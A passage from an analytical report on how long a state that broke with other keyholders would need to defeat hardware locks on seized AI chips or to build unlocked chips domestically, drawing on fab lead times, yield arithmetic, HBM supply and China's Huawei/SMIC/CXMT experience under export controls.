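The table applies the formulas to 100,000 seized chips. **Every input is an illustrative assumption, not an estimate of how any real lock would perform.** The state has 100 workstations, each in use 20 hours a day.

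| Assumed case | Development time | Time per chip | Share lost | Working chips after 18 months | Working chips after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no work per chip | 12 months | 6 minutes | 1% | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Moderate work per chip | 12 months | 8 hours | 20% | 36,500 | 80,000 |
| Slow work per chip | 24 months | 40 hours | 50% | 0 | 9,000 |
| The lock holds | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |

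In the moderate case, the engineers finish 250 chips a day, of which 200 work. They need 400 days after development ends to process all the seized chips, but the state would have a cluster of 20,000 working chips after the first 100 days. More equipment helps only where the work on each chip is slow. With 1,000 workstations instead of 100, the slow case would yield 50,000 working chips within three years rather than 9,000, while the first case would hardly change.

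An analyst who can't tell which case is right can give each a probability. Suppose the first has a 10% chance and the others 30% each. The average after three years is about 37,000 working chips, but none of the four cases produces a number close to that. A more useful summary is that the state has a 40% chance of getting at least 50,000 chips. The other keyholders might care most about the 10% chance that it gets nearly all the chips soon after the first year.

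The state may have to spend the development time more than once. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that engineers must design security features into a chip before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. A fleet bought over several years would therefore contain several generations of locks, and each might need its own development project. For the same reason, the keyholders can't add new physical defenses to the silicon of chips they have already sold. If several chips share one enclosure, the time per chip should be calculated from the time per enclosure.

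No public test has measured how long it would take to develop a way to defeat a multi-keyholder lock on an AI chip, how long each chip would then take to unlock, or what share of chips would be lost, because there is no known prototype. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) still treated tamper-resistant location tracking, a simpler mechanism, as something governments could require in the next generation of chips. Laboratory tests on a prototype could narrow the range of estimates a lot, though a state would probably keep its own results secret.

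### Whether possession wins in the end

Many people would expect a state that has the chips in its own buildings to unlock them eventually. It can try as often as it likes. If it ruins 1,000 of its 100,000 chips to learn how the rest work, it loses only 1% of the stock. After an open break, it doesn't have to hide the effort. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state assigning thousands of technical experts to the task, and note that hardware security favors the attacker more than cryptography does.

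The state might also have done the development before the seizure, using chips it owned legitimately. In the moderate case, this would bring the first working chips forward by a year. Inspections and intelligence work are the main defenses against such preparation. Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices log when they are switched off, so that inspectors can ask for an explanation.

Designers can give each chip different secrets, so that unlocking one chip doesn't unlock the next. Petrie's main design stores no secret on the chip, only the public half of a key pair, which can check a license but can't create one. Petrie argues that putting thousands of separate security blocks on a chip would reverse the attacker's usual advantage of needing only one success, since the attacker must get past most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If that's right, the blocks would raise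 both the time needed to unlock each chip and the share of chips lost in the attempt. Petrie would also mix several block designs in each chip, so that one design mistake doesn't defeat the whole lock.

Expiring licenses stop the state from using the chips while it tries to unlock them, though they don't make the chips harder to unlock. A short license can also run out on a legitimate owner when a communication link fails. Petrie suggests lifetimes of days, partly to leave time for repairs. Firmware that expires would also stop the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions might last only about a month, so that owners have to install bug fixes quickly, and that later versions could last longer.

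Waiting greatly reduces the value of the chips to a state that wants to keep up with its rivals. In the moderate case, the last chips are ready after about 25 months. If the world's stock of compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will have grown almost sevenfold by then, and the 80,000 surviving chips will provide a share of world compute only 12% as large as the original 100,000 did. A state with a fixed target loses much less. If the chips are H100s, 80,000 are too few to repeat the Grok 4 run in 100 days with the original methods, but two years of improvements in algorithms would reduce the number needed to between 18,000 and 58,000.

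A rich and determined state that holds the chips therefore probably has the advantage over the lock if it has unlimited time. But a lock that takes two or three years to defeat could still preserve the other keyholders' lead, even if it couldn't stop the state from reaching a particular capability. If one solution unlocked every chip, the lock would do neither for long. Nobody has measured which of these cases a real lock would resemble, so an estimate should show the result both with and without seized chips.

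### The rest of the site

The state also gets the building, the grid connection, the cooling, the network and perhaps the staff. It can use most of these for unlocked chips immediately, whether or not it can unlock the seized ones, which saves the time needed to build a new site.

Suppose the seized site holds 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, which draw about 208 megawatts with their share of the surrounding equipment. The same power would run about 141,000 H100s, nearly enough for the Grok 4 run. The locked B200s are rated at about 250,000 H100e, so the state could recover a little over half of the site's former computing capacity without unlocking anything. But it would need 141,000 unlocked H100s that weren't already running elsewhere, such as smuggled chips still in their boxes. If all its chips already had power, the state would gain very little from the site.

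Replacing the chips would take some work. Petrie and Aarne note that most existing data centers cool their chips with air, while Nvidia's newer NVL72 racks, which hold 72 chips each, bring liquid directly to the chips. A hall built for those racks might need new cooling equipment before it could take older air-cooled servers, and it might have too little floor space because those servers are bulkier.

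Some of the network could be locked too. Ordinary cables and switches should be reusable if they fit the new servers. But Petrie and Aarne think the best place for a third party to add flexHEG functions is the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Switches that process data as well as forward it would also need to be flexHEG devices. The state would have to replace any locked network equipment or find another way to connect its chips, so an estimate of what it gains should count the network separately from the building.

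Staff who know the site could save the state months of mistakes, especially in handling power and cooling faults. Local employees would probably be easier to keep than foreign specialists. A foreign owner might withdraw its software and technical support. Running a data center is a different skill from unlocking chips, so the site staff couldn't do much of the development work described above.

Locked chips in storage need almost no power, so the state can fill the site with unlocked chips while its engineers try to unlock the seized ones. If they succeed, the seized chips will need electricity and cooling, and the state will have to find a second site or remove some of the new chips. An estimate that counts both groups of chips should not assume that the same power supply can run both at once.

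## Making AI chips at home, stage by stage

A state that already controls a chip designer and the right factories might have its own unlocked chips running in about six months. A state that has to build the factories can expect to wait around five years, probably longer if foreign toolmakers refuse to help.

### From design to working servers

The table gives typical lead times for companies that already know how to do each job.

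| Stage | Usual lead time | Main suppliers | Overlap with other stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | About 2 years for a new chip | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Google; design software mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens | Can run while a factory is under construction |
| Masks | Several weeks to 3 months | TSMC, Samsung and Intel for their own factories; specialists in Japan and the US | Production can start once the first masks are ready |
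| Logic wafers | 3–4 months | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | Runs alongside HBM |
| HBM | 4–5 months | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Runs alongside logic wafers |
| Advanced packaging | 1–2 months | Mostly TSMC; also Amkor, ASE and Intel | Has to wait for both logic dies and HBM |
| Testing | Days to weeks | Test machines from Advantest (Japan) and Teradyne (US) | Some before packaging, some after |
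| Server assembly | Several weeks | Mostly Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron | Most other server parts can be ready in advance |
| Software | Years from scratch, almost nothing for a familiar chip | Nvidia, Google and AMD | Can run alongside everything after the basic design |

A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and an advanced chip needs dozens of them. The factory, or fab, uses the masks to print many dies on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. At the newest nodes, fabs print the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes the machines for this. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by others, produces about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026).

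Separate fabs make memory dies and stack them to form HBM. Packaging connects the stacks to the logic dies through an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with thousands of tiny wires. Testing the dies before packaging is important because one bad die can ruin a package full of good memory.

Logic wafers and HBM can go through their fabs at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

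time to first servers = design change + masks + the longer of (logic wafers, HBM) + packaging and testing + server assembly

Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished AI chip, which is at the fast end of the range in the table. Server assembly adds another month, so the state would need at least about six months even if it had nothing to redesign. Fabs can rush a few priority wafers, but not their whole output.

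Software adds no time when the chip is familiar, but a new design needs programs that divide the work among thousands of chips and keep each one busy. Epoch AI cites a test in which one of Nvidia's GB300 systems produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one software framework and 9,228 with another. Poor software could waste most of the capacity of a cluster that took years to build. Huawei first released its alternative to Nvidia's software in 2018, and Epoch AI still considers it years behind.

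### Why large dies are harder to make

Defects land more or less at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to catch one. The simplest formula for yield is

yield = e<sup>−(defects per unit of area × die area)</sup>

Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip with an area of 137 mm² and an assumed yield of 70%. The formula then implies about 0.26 defects per square centimeter. A die of 800 mm², close to the largest that a lithography machine can print, has 5.84 times the area. It works only if an area equal to 5.84 phone chips is free of defects:

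0.70<sup>800/137</sup> = 0.70<sup>5.84</sup> ≈ 0.12

The same factory would get a 12% yield on the large die. About 65 dies of that size fit on a wafer, so 8 of them would work.

The number of wafers a state needs depends heavily on die yield. Suppose it wants 146,000 chips like the H100, enough for the Grok 4 training run. If each chip has one 800 mm² die and 90% of packages work, the state needs about 20,000 wafers at a 12% die yield, but only about 3,600 at 70%.

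A designer can also split the chip into two smaller dies. At the same defect density, about 35% of 400 mm² dies work, so a wafer provides around 50 good ones, enough for 25 two-die chips instead of 8 single-die chips. Packaging is harder, though, because the two dies need very fast connections to work as one chip.

The formula underestimates the yield of most AI chips, because designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones. The H100, for example, has 144 blocks of processing cores on its die but uses only 132. Yield also improves as engineers find the causes of defects. Halving the defect density in the example would raise the yield of the 800 mm² die from 12% to 35%. The yield of a new fab's first wafers is therefore a poor guide to how many chips it will eventually produce.

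### A state that controls a designer and a fab

A state with authority over a chip designer and a working fab can order a version of the chip without the lock. How long it waits depends mainly on where the lock is. If the lock is in firmware that only the designer can sign, the designer might remove it in weeks, although a sensible scheme would divide signing power among several keyholders so that no one company could do this alone. A flexHEG device has its guarantee processor next to the AI chip, so the manufacturer might be able to leave the processor out without changing the logic die. Petrie's off-switch would be much harder to remove because its thousands of security blocks are spread through the chip's logic.

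The quickest solution may be to go back to the last unlocked design. The masks might still exist, engineers know the chip, and its software works. But the fab must still be able to run the old process. TSMC said in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it was converting tools from 5 nm to 3 nm production in Taiwan. A few years after a switch to locked chips, the line that made the last unlocked ones might no longer exist.

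The next table adds up the stages. **The design times are assumptions.**

| Unlocked design | Design change | New masks | Production and assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last unlocked chip, with masks and line intact | None | None | 6 months | 6 months |
| Lock confined to a few layers | 2 months | 1 month | 6 months | 9 months |
| Lock spread through the logic | 6–12 months | 2 months | 6 months | 14–20 months |

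A serious mistake in the redesign could add another half year, because the fab would have to start new wafers. A government could avoid some of this delay by preparing an unlocked design before it broke with the other keyholders. It could then start production on the day of the break.

Once the first chips arrive, the rest should follow quickly, because the fab is already running at scale. TSMC expects its Arizona campus to produce tens of thousands of wafers a month, and the 3,600 wafers in the earlier example would be a small part of that. A government could also put its own order ahead of other customers' orders. Apple says that TSMC's first Arizona fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The government could have AI chips made in place of many of those phone and watch chips, if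 the design suited the fab's process.

Moving capacity between AI chips has a commercial precedent. CNAS reports that in March 2026, when H200 sales to China stalled, Nvidia moved its share of TSMC's capacity from that chip to its newer Vera Rubin generation. Nvidia did not need a new fab to do this.

HBM and packaging are more likely to hold the state back. Each H100 has five stacks of HBM, so 146,000 working chips would take about 810,000 stacks if 10% of packages failed. Few countries have a large HBM industry, and a state without one would have to rely on stockpiles, imports or weaker memory. Its fab would also need spare parts, chemicals and service for foreign machines. So a state that controls a designer and a logic fab but lacks the rest of the supply chain can't count on the times in the table.

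### Arizona's missing packaging plant

TSMC's Arizona fabs show that a country can have the most difficult factory in the chain and still be unable to finish an AI chip domestically. The first fab began volume production on a 4 nm process in late 2024. In July 2026 it produced some of the first American-made dies for Nvidia's GB300, but they still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*).

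Flying the dies to a packaging plant normally adds only days. But in a dispute between keyholders, whoever controlled the plant could keep the dies or insist on adding a lock.

TSMC is trying to fill the gap. It signed a ten-year agreement with the packaging company Amkor to expand capacity in Arizona, according to *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Chen, 2026). It also began early construction work on its own packaging plant there in 2026. TrendForce (2025) relayed a report that TSMC thought it could no longer wait for a new site outside its existing campus.

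A packaging plant takes less time than a logic fab once the building is ready. TrendForce reported that one phase of TSMC's site in Chiayi, Taiwan, would receive equipment in 2026 and start mass production in 2027. A state that planned ahead could build its packaging plant while it built the fab. The Arizona gap exists partly because of the order in which TSMC chose to build, so it is not a good measure of how fast a government that prioritized packaging could move.

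### A state that has to build the industry

A state without a suitable fab faces a much longer wait. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, according to SemiWiki. TSMC therefore needs three to five years in total, even with its experience and a process it already understands. For a new node, it estimates five to seven years to develop the technology, build the capacity and ramp up production.

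Japan's situation is closer to a newcomer's. Rapidus, founded in 2022 with heavy government support, is trying to make 2 nm chips in a country that had fallen several generations behind. It licensed technology from IBM and bought an EUV machine from ASML. The next table compares Rapidus with the first two Arizona fabs.

| Plant | Start | First output | Volume output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
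| Arizona, first fab (4 nm) | TSMC announced the project in May 2020 | Test wafers in April 2024 | Late 2024 | Part of $65 billion for three fabs |
| Arizona, second fab (3 nm) | Construction had begun by December 2022 | None announced | Planned for the third quarter of 2027 | Part of the same $65 billion |
| Rapidus (2 nm) | Founded in August 2022; construction began in September 2023 | First test transistors in July 2025 | Planned for the fiscal year starting in April 2027 | About ¥5 trillion, or more than $30 billion |

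The first Arizona fab took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production. The second will take nearly five years from the start of construction if TSMC keeps to its current plan. When TSMC (2022) announced the second fab, it expected production to begin in 2026. It later moved the target to the second half of 2027, and in October 2026 it brought the target forward to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张, in *台积电法说会*.

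Work inside the finished building took up most of the second fab's remaining time. GeekRadar notes that the structure was complete in 2025, but the equipment was not due to start moving in until the fourth quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). Engineers then have to get the machines to produce usable chips consistently, and customers have to check that their designs work on the new line. A fab could therefore look complete in a satellite photograph two years before its first large shipments.

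Rapidus made its first test transistors less than three years after its founding. That is fast, but a working transistor is much easier to make than an 800 mm² die with a good yield. If Rapidus meets its planned date for volume production, Japan will have needed about five years from the company's founding, with full access to American technology and European machines. A state that had broken with those suppliers would not have that access.

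The cost would be high but manageable for a large country. The Arizona project has grown from $12 billion to $265 billion, mainly because TSMC now plans many more plants. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) includes 12 fabs and packaging facilities in that total, or about $22 billion each. The first three fabs also averaged about $22 billion, based on Focus Taiwan's figure of $65 billion for all three.

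A government could probably beat some of these dates by waiving permits, working around the clock and paying for equipment before the building was ready. TSMC itself builds faster at home. In October 2026 it announced an additional 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, according to 张. That is less than two years after the announcement, though preparation may have started earlier. TSMC can send experienced staff there from nearby fabs and use suppliers that already serve them, while a new industry has no such staff or suppliers.

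The state could instead use an older process, which would make the logic dies easier to produce. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, on a 7 nm process that used deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, an older method that needs no EUV machines. An A100 is worth about 0.32 H100e, so matching 146,000 H100s would take about 456,000 A100s. At a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 90%, the state would need about 11,000 wafers instead of 3,600, and more than 2.5 million stacks of HBM instead of 810,000. It would also need more packaging and electricity.

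If foreign companies refused to sell any chipmaking tools, the state would first have to build an industry to make them. Arizona and Rapidus don't show how long that takes, because both could buy the best tools in the world. Their five years is a favorable case for a state starting without a fab, which could need longer.

A fab's long life matters as well as the long time it takes to build. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, includes a draft treaty that would control sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips. The reason given is that AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a fab can keep making new ones. In the worst case described, a country joins the treaty, builds a supply chain and then withdraws. On the timelines used here, that country would then wait six to twenty months for unlocked chips instead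 of five years.

### The world shortage of leading-edge capacity

A state without a fab may struggle to buy production from someone else's, since in 2026 even the largest American companies could not buy all the capacity they wanted. CNAS reports that TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and that Google reportedly could not meet its chip production target because it had not secured enough. In November 2025, Wei said that demand for TSMC's advanced processes was about three times what the company could produce.

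TSMC ran its 3 nm lines near or above their planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance. Customers had already booked its 2 nm capacity through 2028, and they booked all the capacity of its planned fourth Arizona fab before construction began. The shortage seems likely to last, since in October 2026 TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*).

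The same article reports that TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only about 4–9% a year. AI compute could grow far faster because chips improved and AI companies outbid phone makers and other customers for existing capacity. CNAS thinks outbidding other customers is reaching its limits on some production lines. If it is right, the growth rates used for the world's stock of chips may be too high for the next few years. A departing state would then find it somewhat easier to reach a fixed share of world compute.

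Memory is also in short supply. HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and the three main producers cut investment in 2023 and 2024. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could continue until 2030. A state that controlled a logic fab but bought its HBM abroad would have to compete for it with the world's richest companies, even before any embargo.

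Sources disagree about packaging. In May 2026 CNAS quoted an assessment that it was "tight but easing" and considered wafers and memory the bigger problems. Two months later Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi* calls packaging the industry's tightest bottleneck. The main shortage may have changed during the year, or different customers may be short of different inputs. An estimate of a state's chip output should be the lowest of the separate estimates for each stage.

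During the shortage, a government with authority over a fab can take capacity from existing customers, so a full order book hardly slows it down. But a newcomer has to compete for tools and trained engineers with companies that are expanding as fast as they can. TSMC alone planned to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, roughly twice the early cost estimate for the whole of Rapidus.

### Whether AI shortens the wait

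AI is most likely to speed up design and software, because engineers can test the results on computers. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. Google used the method on its own AI chips, though other researchers disputed how well it compared with existing tools. Arranging the blocks is also only one part of a design project, so doing it faster doesn't reduce the time needed to produce a chip to hours.

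In 2025 Google reported that another system, AlphaEvolve, had simplified an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming AI chip and made an important piece of the code used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster. These improvements don't show how much sooner a complete chip would be ready. AI agents have become much better at large software projects since then, so a state with good models would probably need less time to write chip software than past delays suggest.

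The evidence for faster fabs is much weaker. TSMC still said in July 2026 that a new node takes five to seven years, and Wei said there were "no shortcuts". That figure largely reflects projects that began before today's AI systems existed, so the next ones could be faster. AI might help engineers find the causes of defects sooner and raise yield more quickly. But a wafer still has to go through hundreds of physical steps, and a fab still needs concrete, clean air and machines made by other companies.

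How much time AI saves depends on which stage delays the state most. If AI halved the design time for removing a lock that is spread through the chip's logic, a state that already has a fab would need 11–14 months in total instead of 14–20. A state that needs five years to build a fab would save no time, because it can design the chip during construction.

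## What China built under export controls

China is the only country that has had to build a large AI chip industry after losing its foreign suppliers. Three companies have built most of that industry. Huawei designs the Ascend series, the most common Chinese AI chips. SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, makes logic dies for Ascend chips. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun to make HBM.

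### The first three years

Huawei was already a strong chip designer when the United States put it on the Entity List in May 2019. TSMC could still make Huawei's designs, and that August Huawei launched the TSMC-made Ascend 910, rated at about twice the speed of Nvidia's best AI chip at the time. In May 2020 the United States extended the restrictions to foreign factories that used American tools, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. According to Caixin Global (2025), the 2020 sanctions pushed production to mainland China.

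September 2020 is therefore the most useful starting date for measuring China's progress. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, later found that SMIC had been shipping a small 7 nm-class chip for bitcoin mining since July 2021. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose main processor was made with an improved version of the same process. So China took about three years after the cutoff to put an advanced domestic chip in a mass-market product. SMIC had started developing the process before the cutoff, so an industry starting from nothing would have needed longer.

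AI chips, which have much larger dies, took longer than phone chips. Huawei still shipped hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips in 2024, with a lot of foreign help.

### The dies from TSMC

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), estimates that Huawei got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought roughly $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch AI calls a shell company. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

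These dies could have supplied Huawei's whole AI chip business for two years. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, which have one logic die each. They expected 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the more powerful 910C, which has two. Together these chips contain about 2 to 2.2 million dies. If a fifth of all packages failed, Huawei would have used at most about 2.75 million. SMIC made some of the dies, but these shipments don't show that SMIC alone could have supplied a program of that size.

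The shipment figures are disputed. According to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure.

### The memory stockpile

Huawei also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China between those dates, out of 11.4 million that it supplied directly. Other channels raised the total to 13 million.

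A 910C needs eight of these stacks. If 80% of packages worked, the 7 million stacks bought in those few weeks were enough for 700,000 chips, or about 550,000 H100e. That is nearly four times the 146,000 H100e needed for the Grok 4 run. A state with a month's warning before it loses a component can evidently buy a lot of it, if a supplier is willing to sell.

Epoch AI calculates that Huawei entered 2026 with enough memory for about 280,000 more 910Cs. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 166 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes per stack. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used about 122 million gigabytes, including memory lost in failed packages, which left about 45 million.

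Smuggled HBM made the stockpile last longer. Two distributors of Samsung's memory allegedly sold restricted HBM to China, and Patel and colleagues describe shipments of non-functional chips with real HBM attached. They thought these shipments had stopped by September 2025. Epoch AI estimates the amount smuggled from unusual jumps in the distributors' monthly revenue, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. By that estimate, using smuggled HBM in 2025 left enough in the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs in 2026.

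### Making 7 nm-class chips without EUV

SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018, but the Dutch government never let ASML deliver it. SMIC instead uses DUV machines, which print with light of a much longer wavelength. One DUV exposure can print lines about 80 nm apart, while the tightest layers of a 7 nm-class chip need lines 40 nm apart or closer. SMIC therefore uses multipatterning, which means dividing the pattern of one layer among several exposures, or printing coarse lines and using thin films along their edges to make finer ones. TSMC's first 7 nm process also relied on multipatterning, so the method can work well.

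Every extra pass takes machine time and adds another chance of misalignment, which can ruin the die. The method also gets harder at each new node. Epoch AI puts the density of N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production, at 113 million transistors per square millimeter. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips has 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20% denser, and doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade.

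In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that close to 40% of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, up from about 20% a year earlier. Huawei's next design should raise the yield further because its dies are smaller. The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². If 40% of the larger dies work, the same density of defects would leave about 58% of the smaller ones working. A wafer has room for roughly 80 large dies or 140 small ones, so it would provide enough working dies for 16 of the 910C or 40 of the 950. Each 950 is slower than a 910C, but the total computing power from one wafer would rise from about 13 to 20 H100e.

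At that yield, SMIC could make the dies for a million 950s a year with about 2,600 wafers a month, even if a fifth of the packages failed. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated its capacity for 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and concluded that logic dies would no longer limit Ascend production. So about five years after the cutoff, China had enough advanced logic capacity for a large AI chip program, though at a density TSMC had passed years before.

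China made this progress largely with imported machines. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but in 2024 it spent $7.3 billion and was the world's fourth-largest customer. Patel and colleagues report that Japan and the Netherlands often adopted American restrictions six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese companies time to order years' worth of tools. Some ASML machines that can make 7 nm-class chips remained legal to sell to China. A state without access to such machines couldn't expect to repeat SMIC's progress in five years.

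### China's own EUV machine

A domestic EUV machine would remove much of SMIC's disadvantage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI also expects China's lithography efforts to produce results only after 2030.

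ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and chips made with its machines first went on sale in 2019. China should need less time because it knows that the method works and can copy parts of the solution. But a chip factory needs machines that run reliably around the clock, with mirrors, masks and light sources that few companies can make. Even if the government meets its target, the first working chips will come eight years after Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier.

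### What Huawei is making in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It bases the 2026 figure on memory supply, estimating how much of each type of memory Huawei could get and which Ascend model could use it. The table shows the result. The unit counts and the H100e total are Epoch AI's, and the chips' ratings determine how that total divides among the four rows.

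| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Chips with foreign memory make up about a third of the units but 43% of the compute. Chips with Chinese HBM provide only about 14%. The largest group avoids the shortage by using memory that is easier to make but slower. The 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei sells it mainly for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt, because prefill depends less on memory speed than writing the answer does. In most other work, the 950PR's total of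 380,000 H100e would therefore match the output of fewer than 380,000 H100s.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output in H100 equivalents would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, so the estimated number of Huawei chips is probably about right, though the mix of chips is less certain.

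### CXMT's slow start with HBM

CXMT, founded in 2016, became competitive in ordinary memory within a decade, according to SemiAnalysis. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to make because thousands of vertical wires must connect the stacked dies. DIGITIMES reported that CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, ahead of mass production planned for 2026. Analysts at the time put the company three to four years behind the leaders. In 2026, Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT's HBM3 was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production that year.

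CXMT began trial production of the next generation, HBM3E, in August 2026 and expects volume production at the end of the year, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026). The same article reports that the memory performs more like HBM3. Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, are testing it, and The Investor reports that they could use it in products in 2027.

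CXMT's HBM3E yield is very low. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) gives 20–30%. HardverFokusz.hu gives 30% for making the memory dies and 70% for the later steps, which multiply to 21%. Raising the yield from 21% to 60% would give CXMT almost three times as many usable stacks from the same wafers. A company with competitors would probably wait for a better yield, but CXMT's customers are short of memory and can't legally buy it from the three leading makers. A locked-out state would be in the same position and could also start production early if it accepted the waste.

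Production time also matters while output is growing this fast. By some estimates, an Ascend takes about eight months to go from wafer to finished chip, while Epoch AI assumes five. The longer estimates may include the production of SMIC's logic wafers, which multipatterning slows down, or time spent waiting between factories.

While production is growing, a longer delay between starting a wafer and finishing its chips reduces the number of chips finished that year. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will be starting 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Suppose the monthly rate rose steadily from zero at the start of 2025 to 5,000, and then steadily to 30,000. With a delay of five months, about 106,000 wafers would become chips during 2026. With a delay of eight months, about 63,000 would, or 40% fewer. Once production levels off, the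 delay no longer affects how many chips are finished each year.

### 2028 and 2030

The stockpile should run out in 2026, so later output depends much more on Chinese memory. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to be starting 55,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets all the HBM XMC makes. It also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. With this supply alone, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's expected output.

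That is only slightly more than Huawei's total for 2026, but the two figures count different chips. The output that Chinese HBM can support grows about eightfold, from 120,000 H100e to 1 million, and most of that growth replaces chips that used foreign memory. The 2028 figure also excludes chips like the 950PR. Huawei's published roadmap includes no more chips of this kind, but the company could change its plans if HBM stays scarce.

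Limited HBM supply accounts for less of Huawei's gap with Nvidia over time. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much compute out of each gigabyte. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in HBM supply to fall to 11 times by 2028, but its lead in compute per gigabyte to rise to 9 times because its chips will have improved faster than Huawei's. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models, and by that measure Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would be about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028.

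In a deliberately optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China's memory makers start 2 million wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e that year, which is 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The estimate is rough because it relies on a future chip, the Ascend 980, whose specifications Huawei hasn't published.

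Smuggled memory could also raise the total. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese makers, it could make about 11 million H100e that year. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. In 2025, Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all its logic dies. That would have been about 4 million H100e, more than four times what Epoch AI now expects. A state with good logic factories could therefore lose most of its potential output to a memory shortage.

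### Large systems and weak software

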